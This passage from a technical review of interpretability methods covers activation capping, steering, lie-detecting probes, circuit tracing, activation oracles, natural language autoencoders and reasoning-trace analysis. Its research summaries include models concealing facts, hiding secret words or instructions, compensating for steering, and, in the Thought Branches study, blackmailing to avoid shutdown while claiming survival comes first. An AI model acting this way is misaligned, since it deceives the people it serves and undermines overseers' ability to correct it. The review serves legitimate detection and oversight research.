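Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the rule adds 2v to an activation at position 3 and leaves one at position 6 unchanged. They capped eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, and set τ to the 25th percentile of positions in the role-play data.

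Capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and τ using these same measures, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. In individual replayed conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions and Llama from endorsing a user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models.

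### What a successful intervention proves

If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction can cause it, but the model may normally produce the behaviour another way. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy using role vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, which Lu's group had released. On average, the role vectors had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. They were almost perpendicular to the purpose-built vector, so very different directions can have much the same effect. Similarly, Boxo and colleagues identified between 20 and nearly 100 directions related to deception in a single model by repeatedly removing the direction a probe had found and looking for another.

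Steering with random vectors of equal size shows how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the model. On Gemma, ten random vectors barely changed sycophancy, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and their effects varied so much that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. The purpose-built vector did no better by this measure. Without this comparison, the results on Qwen would have looked stronger than those on Gemma. Unsteered Qwen sided with the user 84% of the time, so almost any disruption could push it towards an even split.

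The same control is useful for detectors. On the false denials of knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues found that the top 2.5% of random directions in Llama had an AUC of at least 0.926, close to the trained probe's 0.936. This is probably because of the answers' wording, since checking whether an answer denied knowledge, without reading any activations, gave 0.916.

They therefore compared lies and honest answers that consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions built from deceptive role-play did no better than the best random ones. The probe still did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.779 against 0.733 for the top of the random range. A direction built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial, scored 0.793 on Llama. It also beat the random range on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma,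 where the test had only 34 lies.

A probe that detects a behaviour well may still have little influence on it. Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama in 27 scenarios that gave it a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Adding a role-play direction lowered its disclosure rate from 48% to 20%, while two random directions had no such effect. Adding the probe's direction lowered the rate by only nine percentage points, which could be chance. The role-play direction also made the answers sound like the deceptive characters, so it may have worked by changing the model's style rather than by making it decide to conceal something.

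Removing a component when the behaviour occurs without steering is a better test of whether the model normally uses that component than steering alone. Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B system prompts that produce a trait, then zeroed the outputs of the heads they had identified. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads did not have this effect. This suggests that the model relies on the identified heads when a prompt asks for a persona, though it may use others when a trait comes from fine-tuning.

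## Tracing computations and describing activations in words

Circuit tracing follows a computation from layer to layer to study how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. A steering experiment can show that a direction affects the answer, but neither steering nor a feature dictionary for one layer can show how the model reached it. The Jacobian lens, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders turn activations directly into words. With a dictionary, someone has to label tens of thousands of features before it is much use for reading an activation.

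### How circuit tracing works

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. Anthropic then released an open-source library for it with Decode Research, which now maintains it. The library, documented on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, explains one answer at a time.

1. **Replace each MLP with a transcoder.** For a given token, the MLP's output becomes

   MLP(h) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b + r

   where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and r is whatever the transcoder got wrong. The graph includes r as an "error node", so the replacement gives exactly the same answer as the original model on this prompt.

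2. **Hold the attention patterns fixed.** The library records how much each token attended to the earlier ones and treats those numbers as constants, along with the rescaling inside each layer. Doubling a feature then exactly doubles its direct contribution to later ones.

3. **Compute the contributions.** The direct contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

   c(s → t) = f_s · (w_t · P d_s)

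   where w_t is the encoder row of feature t, and P is the fixed linear path between them through the residual stream and attention. If f_s is 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, feature s contributes 1.5. The contributions from all features, tokens, errors and constants add up to the target's value before its activation function.

4. **Prune the graph.** By default, the library considers up to 7,500 features and works backwards from the most likely next tokens. It keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, and the connections that account for 98%.

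5. **Intervene.** The graph describes the replacement, so researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

The library's tutorial uses Google's Gemma 2 2B to repeat an earlier experiment on Claude. Gemma completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

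In the graph, the token "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that make the names of capitals more likely. Both groups contribute to features that promote "Austin". The graph shows Texas as an intermediate step, which the model never writes in its output. Suppressing the Texas features makes "Austin" less likely. Replacing them with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changes the answer to "Sacramento". People chose the groups of features and named them.

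Neuronpedia scores graphs by how much of the computation they explain. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to answer that passes through features without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that doesn't come from errors, weighted by each node's influence. For a set of graphs about US capitals, which Giuseppe Birardi simplified automatically, the scores were about 0.54 and 0.83. Errors supplied about 17% of the direct inputs, but nearly half of the total influence passed through at least one error node. The second share is larger because a path can pass through an error at any step. For example, if 83% of the influence avoided errors at each step, about 57% would avoid them over three steps. Simplifying the graphs may also have lowered the scores.

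The library's documentation gives no typical error share for Llama or Qwen. Some older graphs for Llama 3.2 1B showed too large an error share because of a bug that Decode Research fixed in version 0.3.1.

### Which models researchers can trace

The only Llama model on the library's list of ready-made transcoders is Llama 3.2 1B. The list also covers Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and its largest model is Gemma 3 27B. According to Neuronpedia, the library can now run other models from Hugging Face's Transformers if the user writes a simple mapping, but those models still need transcoders. Llama Scope has a set for Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page lists only Goodfire's single-layer SAE.

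The size of transcoders is a serious obstacle in large models. A set covering every layer of Llama 3.3 70B would have more weights than the model itself if each transcoder were as wide as Goodfire's dictionary probably is, and the same is true of SAEs. Many of the clearest graphs use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. Each feature needs a separate direction for each of those layers, so a cross-layer transcoder with as many features per layer would have about 1.8 trillion weights.

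Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why one token attended to another. A team at Fudan University has built replacements for attention as well as the MLPs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers them for Qwen3-1.7B. Graphs built with these replacements show which pairs of features caused a token to attend to an earlier one. Transluce, a research group, traces the MLP neurons of Llama and Qwen models without using transcoders. This removes the transcoder's errors, but single neurons are often harder to interpret, so the software groups them and describes each group automatically.

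### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is an easy way to put an activation into words. It treats the activation as the output of the last layer and shows which tokens it makes likely. It works badly in early layers, where the model often represents the same concept in a different direction than in the last layer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference. For each layer ℓ, they compute a matrix

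J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation at token t would affect the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. Averaging this derivative over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives J_ℓ, the effect such a change tends to have. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and converts the result into a ranked list of tokens, as the model does with its last layer's activation.

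The researchers tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the model named its choice. Swapping the strengths of the soccer and rugby directions made the model answer "Rugby". In another test, the model copied an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens gave "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

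They also split concept vectors into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. But when they used it to swap one concept for another, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength.

A word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. For example, "past" never appeared in the lens when Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but it did appear when the question was about the tense. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

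Neuronpedia provides lenses for 36 open-weight models, the largest a 70B Llama. In its example, Qwen answers how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and "spiders" ranks first in the lens's output although the model never writes the word. In smaller models, swaps easily went too far and worked better when applied to fewer layers. The community collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* on Hugging Face covers models up to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mixture-of-experts model. The detailed tests were on Claude, so it is unclear how many of their results apply to these models.

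For Llama 3.1 8B, the matrices for all 32 layers take up only about 1 GB, but computing them exactly requires a backward pass for each of the 4,096 entries in the final vector, on every prompt. Hugging Face's *jspace-lenses* instead estimates them from 32 random projections.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and one closed Claude model. Each oracle starts as a copy of its target, the model it will describe.

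The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target's activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a similar effect.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, and in others it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the activations, and researchers can generate examples of this kind from any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

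In one test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On versions of Gemma trained to hide a secret word, the oracle succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best such method. But the oracles often guessed wrong and rarely expressed doubt.

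In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented details and vagueness in oracles' answers. They trained oracles on questions about how a model's chain of thought would continue, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the text so far. Answers became more specific, but the researchers call the gain in capability marginal.

The number of activations the oracle receives also affects the quality of its answers. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from one activation and 2.10 from the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text. But Bauer and colleagues found that in many other cases, reading the chain of thought gives the same insight.

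### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the target together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimizes

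L = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training reinforces those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation most closely. Without initial training the verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. After this step, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80% for the Claude models they studied.

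In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model is processing, and further training didn't make these rarer. Claims about the text's general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

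Anthropic released autoencoders for several open-weight models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B. Neuronpedia hosts an 8-bit version of the verbalizer for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers unchanged to copies of four models that had learned to hint at a secret word. The descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

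### Does the description come from the activation?

A verbalizer or an oracle is itself a language model with its own knowledge, so it may recover the original text from the activations and then answer as any model could, or make a plausible guess. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B.

A verbalizer trained to read activations averaged 64% on questions such as which currency a country uses, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. High scores on this test therefore don't show that a verbalizer has learned anything from the activations beyond what the text contains.

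Li and colleagues then taught the target model facts about invented people with invented attributes. The verbalizers reported none of these facts correctly. In the reverse experiment, they taught the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The trained verbalizer gave correct answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, although a faithful description would have contained none. Some may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values.

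Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had more varied training, did somewhat better on a similar test. They recovered about 14% of the facts that only the open-weight targets had learned, compared with 5% for an untrained model. This is evidence that they extracted some information from the activations.

Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check, because a description unrelated to the activation gives a poor reconstruction. But Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that this tests only whether the text identifies the activation. If a verbalizer always wrote "king" for "queen", the reconstructor could learn to reverse the error, and the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false.

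*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found evidence of such a gap in the autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. Denamganaï passed different descriptions through the reconstructor and compared the results with the real activation. The activation's own description produced a closer match than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when compared with a copy that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original description produced the closer match only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

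That result came from only 35 conversations and is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The experiment also assumed that the original descriptions were true, which they often aren't. Rewording a description barely affected the reconstruction, so a private code between the two copies probably isn't the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Claude by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French.

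Researchers have proposed several checks:

- **Compare with a model that sees only the text.** If it answers as well, the activations have not demonstrably helped.
- **Ask about facts that only the target has learned.** The describing model then can't answer from its own knowledge.
- **Sample repeatedly.** On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on raised this to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. Agreement helps less if the describing model makes the same mistake every time.
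- **Make the recovered text visible.** Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer from it. A reader can see what each answer rests on, though the method may miss anything the target has inferred but the text doesn't contain.
- **Change the description and steer with the difference**, as in the rhyming test.

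### How model size limits each method

| Method | Largest open-weight models with a ready-made tool | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 27B | a transcoder for every layer |
| Jacobian lens | Llama 70B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | gradients through the whole model |
| Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | fine-tuning a copy of the target |
| Natural language autoencoder | Llama 3.3 70B | training two copies together |

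None of these tools covers DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. An oracle for R1 would need a fine-tuned copy of the 671-billion-parameter model, and an autoencoder would need a second copy for the reconstructor, cut off at the layer whose activations the autoencoder reads.

Autoencoders take the most compute to train of the three methods that produce words. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s (576 GPU-hours), more than six times what the oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B took. Autoencoders are also slow to use, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

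## Studying the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and similar models

Each token in a reasoning model's chain of thought depends on the tokens before it. Companies that sell access to closed reasoning models often hide this text or show only a summary. With open weights, researchers can read all of it and record the activations at every token. They can also stop the model at any sentence, change the text and let it continue.

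### R1 and its distillations

Most studies use R1's distillations, which are Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, rather than R1 itself. R1 needs at least nine 80 GB GPUs, while all but the largest of the distillations fit on one.

R1 and its distillations learned to reason in different ways. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone on problems with checkable answers, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). R1-Zero checked and reconsidered its own work, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples to correct this. The distillations learned to imitate finished text, without this kind of reinforcement learning. The Qwen versions trained on about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had curated with R1.

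Reinforcement learning strengthens a habit such as double-checking if it tends to lead to correct answers, whereas imitation trains a model to write what R1 wrote, whether or not it helps. A distilled model could therefore learn to write "wait" in the right places without learning whatever internal process leads R1 to write it. McKenzie and colleagues found something like this when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic examples of self-correction. The model tried to correct itself more often but was no more likely to succeed when it did. They tried only one training recipe, so other data might work better.

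*ReJump* (2025) compared the structure of models' reasoning, such as how they move between partial solutions, and found that distilled models were usually closer to their teacher than to their base model. But in a preliminary comparison, QwQ-32B, a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, explored and verified more than the R1 distillation of the same size. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and found that a distilled 7B Qwen model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. The paper concludes that distillation adds new reasoning patterns, while reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond what its base model can already do. If so, findings about a distilled model may not hold for R1 and need to be tested on R1 itself.

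### Steering R1 itself

Goodfire used its dictionaries to steer the full R1 and found two effects that it had not met in other models.

Researchers usually steer a model from the first token of its response, but Goodfire found that this failed with R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire also found attention sinks, tokens with far larger activations than normal, towards the end of this opening. In other models, it normally sees them at the beginning of the response.

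Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training text that the model effectively treats them as part of the prompt. The features active in the prompt and opening also differed strongly from those active in the rest of the chain of thought. Researchers could test the hypothesis by starting R1's reasoning with unusual words and checking whether steering then works from the first token.

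The other effect appeared at high steering strengths. Normally, a model steered too strongly with a feature for dogs writes more and more about dogs until its text makes no sense. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. For example, raising a feature for answering quickly made R1 spend less time thinking about the meaning of life. Goodfire's demonstration marks strengths of 5 to 7 as successful, on a scale up to 10.

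Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly recognizes when steering has disturbed its activations too much, and corrects for it. Reasoning models often abandon an approach that isn't working, so their training may have made them more sensitive to their own confusion. If this is right, attempts to suppress a behaviour such as dishonesty by steering could fail because the model compensates for the steering. Goodfire had not systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it.

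Later work on Llama 3.3 70B weakens the idea that only reasoning models recover from steering. Llama is not a reasoning model, but McKenzie and colleagues found that it sometimes interrupts itself and returns to the question while still being steered. It never interrupted itself in 7,892 trials without steering. To find out what prompts the correction, they gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself in 7–13.5% of trials, compared with 2–3% for the steered model, and was also more likely to succeed. Llama can therefore correct itself largely in response to the text of its answer, without detecting anything unusual in its activations.

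Llama stayed on topic after a correction better than the text alone would predict, so reading the text doesn't explain everything. Llama recovered most often at moderate steering strengths, and its text became repetitive at higher ones, whereas R1 returned to normal as the strength increased. Nobody has yet shown that the two effects have the same cause.

### Steering vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

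Researchers can also steer reasoning without a dictionary. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for behaviours that distinguish R1's distillations from ordinary instruct models. Across 100 tasks, five distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. The distilled models also devoted a larger share of their sentences to backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples.

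They then computed a steering vector for each behaviour in three distillations: Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B.

1. Each model wrote chains of thought for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each behaviour.
2. For each labelled passage, the researchers averaged the activations over up to ten tokens, starting with the token just before the passage, where the model may be deciding to change course.
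3. They subtracted the average activation over the whole dataset.
4. They scaled the resulting vector to the length of the average activation at that layer.
5. They used gradients to estimate how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next token, and chose the layer with the largest effect. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in Llama 8B and layer 29 in Qwen 14B.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing made that behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking pointed in moderately similar directions, which makes sense if a model tends to express doubt before changing its approach.

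The evaluation measured how much of each behaviour appeared but not whether the answers were correct, so it does not show whether more backtracking helps a model solve problems or only makes its output longer. GPT-4o also made mistakes in labelling the passages. Because backtracking passages often begin with "Wait", the vector may partly represent that word. To reduce this risk, Venhoff and colleagues excluded early layers where the vectors closely resembled those of individual tokens. They leave open whether their findings apply to models trained by reinforcement learning.

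### How ReasonScore picks features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 19 of the Llama 8B distillation of R1. They used one billion tokens, split evenly between ordinary chats and R1's chains of thought. The dictionary explained 84.2% of the variance with 85 active features per token.

To choose the words, they compared R1's chains of thought with standard written solutions to the same problems. They took the words that were much more common in R1's text, removed those that are common in books generally, and selected ten that express doubt, reflection or a change of approach. Each feature then received a score:

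ReasonScore_i = s_i(near) · H_i^0.7 − s_i(elsewhere)

s_i(near) is feature i's average activation near the ten words, divided by the sum of all features' averages there. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. s_i(elsewhere) is the same calculation for the remaining text. H_i measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one of them to 1 if it responds equally to all ten. A feature that responds equally to five has an H_i of about 0.70, which reduces the first term of its score by about 22%. If a feature responds only to "wait", its first term is zero.

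The researchers kept the 200 features with the highest scores. After reading examples of each, they judged that 46 clearly represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

To steer with a feature, they added its direction at twice the feature's highest observed strength. They first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight reduced it by up to four points. They then tested those nine, along with feature 3942, which shortened the model's reasoning, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model gets right when its most common answer over four attempts is counted. The table gives accuracy, followed by the average length of the reasoning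 in thousands of tokens.

| Steering | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| Feature 4395 | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| Feature 16778 | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| Feature 3942 | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |

The paper's abstract reports that steering raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and made reasoning 20.5% longer. Both figures are for MATH-500, but the accuracy gain came from steering feature 4395 and the longer reasoning from steering feature 16778. Steering feature 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME and shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so these results don't show that steering helps by making the model think longer.

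The gains are also small in absolute terms. The 13.4-point improvement on AIME amounts to four more correct answers, and the 2.2-point improvement on MATH-500 amounts to eleven. Choosing the best features on MATH-500 and then reporting their scores on the same benchmark probably makes them look better than they are. The baseline is the model without steering, so the results don't show whether steering with random features at the same strength would have done as well.

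### Does a feature that responds to "wait" do the reasoning?

ReasonScore finds features that are active near certain words. Such a feature could respond to the words themselves, to the style of writing they belong to, or to the process of reconsidering a step, so it is uncertain whether the feature reflects the model's reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, although the text still contained no reasoning.

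For the remaining 248 features, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one detected and wrote counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of these features reliably tracked reasoning. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of written explanations.

The experiments included Galichin and colleagues' own dictionary. Ma and colleagues selected 100 of its features using examples of mathematical reasoning, and 77 responded to the inserted words. When they used more general reasoning, 59 did. However, they didn't select features by ReasonScore, so they didn't directly test the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had chosen. Their criteria were also strict, since they counted even a small increase in activity as a response to inserted words and required a feature to survive up to ten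 rounds of attempts to break it.

Sparsity may lead dictionaries to learn such cues. Suppose an activation contains a cue of strength 1 in one direction, while the rest of its information about the reasoning also has a total length of 1 but is spread roughly evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. Each of those components then has a strength of about 0.1. If the sparsity penalty removes every component below 0.2 and shrinks the others by that amount, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and nearly all the rest is removed. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model and offer it as a possible explanation. The failure of single features therefore doesn't rule out a representation of reasoning spread over many of them.

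Steering a feature that represents only the word "wait" could still improve accuracy, because a reasoning model's earlier output becomes part of its input. If steering makes the model write "wait", it may then recheck a calculation and find an error. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier work improved scores on such benchmarks with simple changes to the text. A useful control for Galichin and colleagues' experiment would be to insert "wait" without steering and see whether accuracy rises as much.

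The same ambiguity affects how some researchers measure backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) counts how often a model writes "wait" or "hmm", after checking that this roughly agrees with the judgments of GPT-4o and of people. This measure is reasonable for ordinary text, but a steering vector that only promoted the word "wait" would also score well, even if the model didn't backtrack more.

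Training dictionaries on longer stretches of text may help. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, so that a feature could describe the content of a passage rather than a single word. When they removed the cue words from examples of backtracking, their best dictionary still detected 66% of the examples, while two kinds of ordinary dictionary detected under 5%. This suggests that the model represents backtracking separately from the words that usually signal it. The result doesn't show that the model uses this representation, and the study would need to be repeated on a reasoning model.

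### Measuring a sentence's effect by resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. They mainly used the Qwen 14B distillation, and examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time.

To test a sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times from just after S, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. Some of the replacements mean nearly the same as S, so the researchers kept only those with a sufficiently different meaning. They then compared the two sets of final answers:

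importance(S) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

The sum runs over the possible answers, where p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without S and q(a) is the share with it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. If the correct answer appears 80% of the time with S and 40% without it, and the other continuations all agree on one wrong answer, the importance is

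0.4 · log(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 · log(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 0.38

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It calculates 5 × 4 = 20, since each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary, and the leading zero in 0110 doesn't count.

From sentences 6 to 12, as the model works toward an answer of 20 digits, continuations become less and less likely to reach the correct answer. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and accuracy rises sharply. It later calculates that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. The paper shows five replacements for sentence 13. The two that proposed converting the number to decimal or step by step led to the correct answer. The other three, including one that began with the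 binary form of the first digit, did not.

An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has chosen a better approach but hasn't yet done the calculation. Across all the problems, the older method assigns most of the importance to calculations, while resampling assigns more to sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty, including backtracking. Calculations often follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, so they add little. The researchers found the same pattern in the Llama 8B distillation.

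They also looked inside the model for signs of which sentences are important. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, typically those containing plans, doubts or checks. Turning off the 512 heads that did this most, out of 1,920, reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while turning off other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%. But the amount of this attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, so attention is a rough guide to importance.

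Resampling requires a lot of compute. The average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations per sentence, each about half the solution's length on average, takes roughly 30 million tokens per solution. The estimate of a sentence's effect is also unreliable when few of the replacement sentences differ in meaning from the original.

### When a removed idea comes back

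When researchers remove a sentence from a chain of thought, the same idea may reappear a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the chain of thought. They call the number of attempts required the sentence's resilience, and they measure the sentence's importance using only the continuations that lack the idea.

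They applied this to four open-weight reasoning models, including the May 2025 version of R1, in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The models often wrote that their own survival came first. These statements disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, with an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more. The experiment suggests that the models wrote the statements about survival mostly as justification, though a reader of the chain of thought might take self-preservation to be the cause of the blackmail.

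Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Researchers who insert "wait" by hand could therefore underestimate the effect of the model's own hesitation.

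Resampling can reveal influences that a chain of thought never mentions. When the Qwen 14B distillation received a hint towards a wrong answer, it sometimes chose that answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers copied the beginning of such a chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually without any single sentence causing a jump. The hint also made the model write "wait" 30% less often, so the hint may have worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

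### How early R1 settles on an answer

Probes can show what a model's activations contain before it states an answer, which resampling can't. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict R1's final choice on multiple-choice questions from its activations up to a given point. Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used probes that learn which earlier tokens to weight most. They compared these probes with a language model that read the same text and judged whether R1 had committed to an answer.

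On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict R1's answer long before the reader could. On one question, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through the four options three times, although the probe predicted one answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On GPQA Diamond, the probe and the reader improved at similar rates, which suggests that R1 was still working out the answer as it wrote.

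R1's expressions of doubt were at least partly genuine. In MMLU responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in other responses. The paper's abstract describes these moments as occurring "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a great deal, which overstates a difference of about two to one. R1 was more likely to reconsider soon after a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond.

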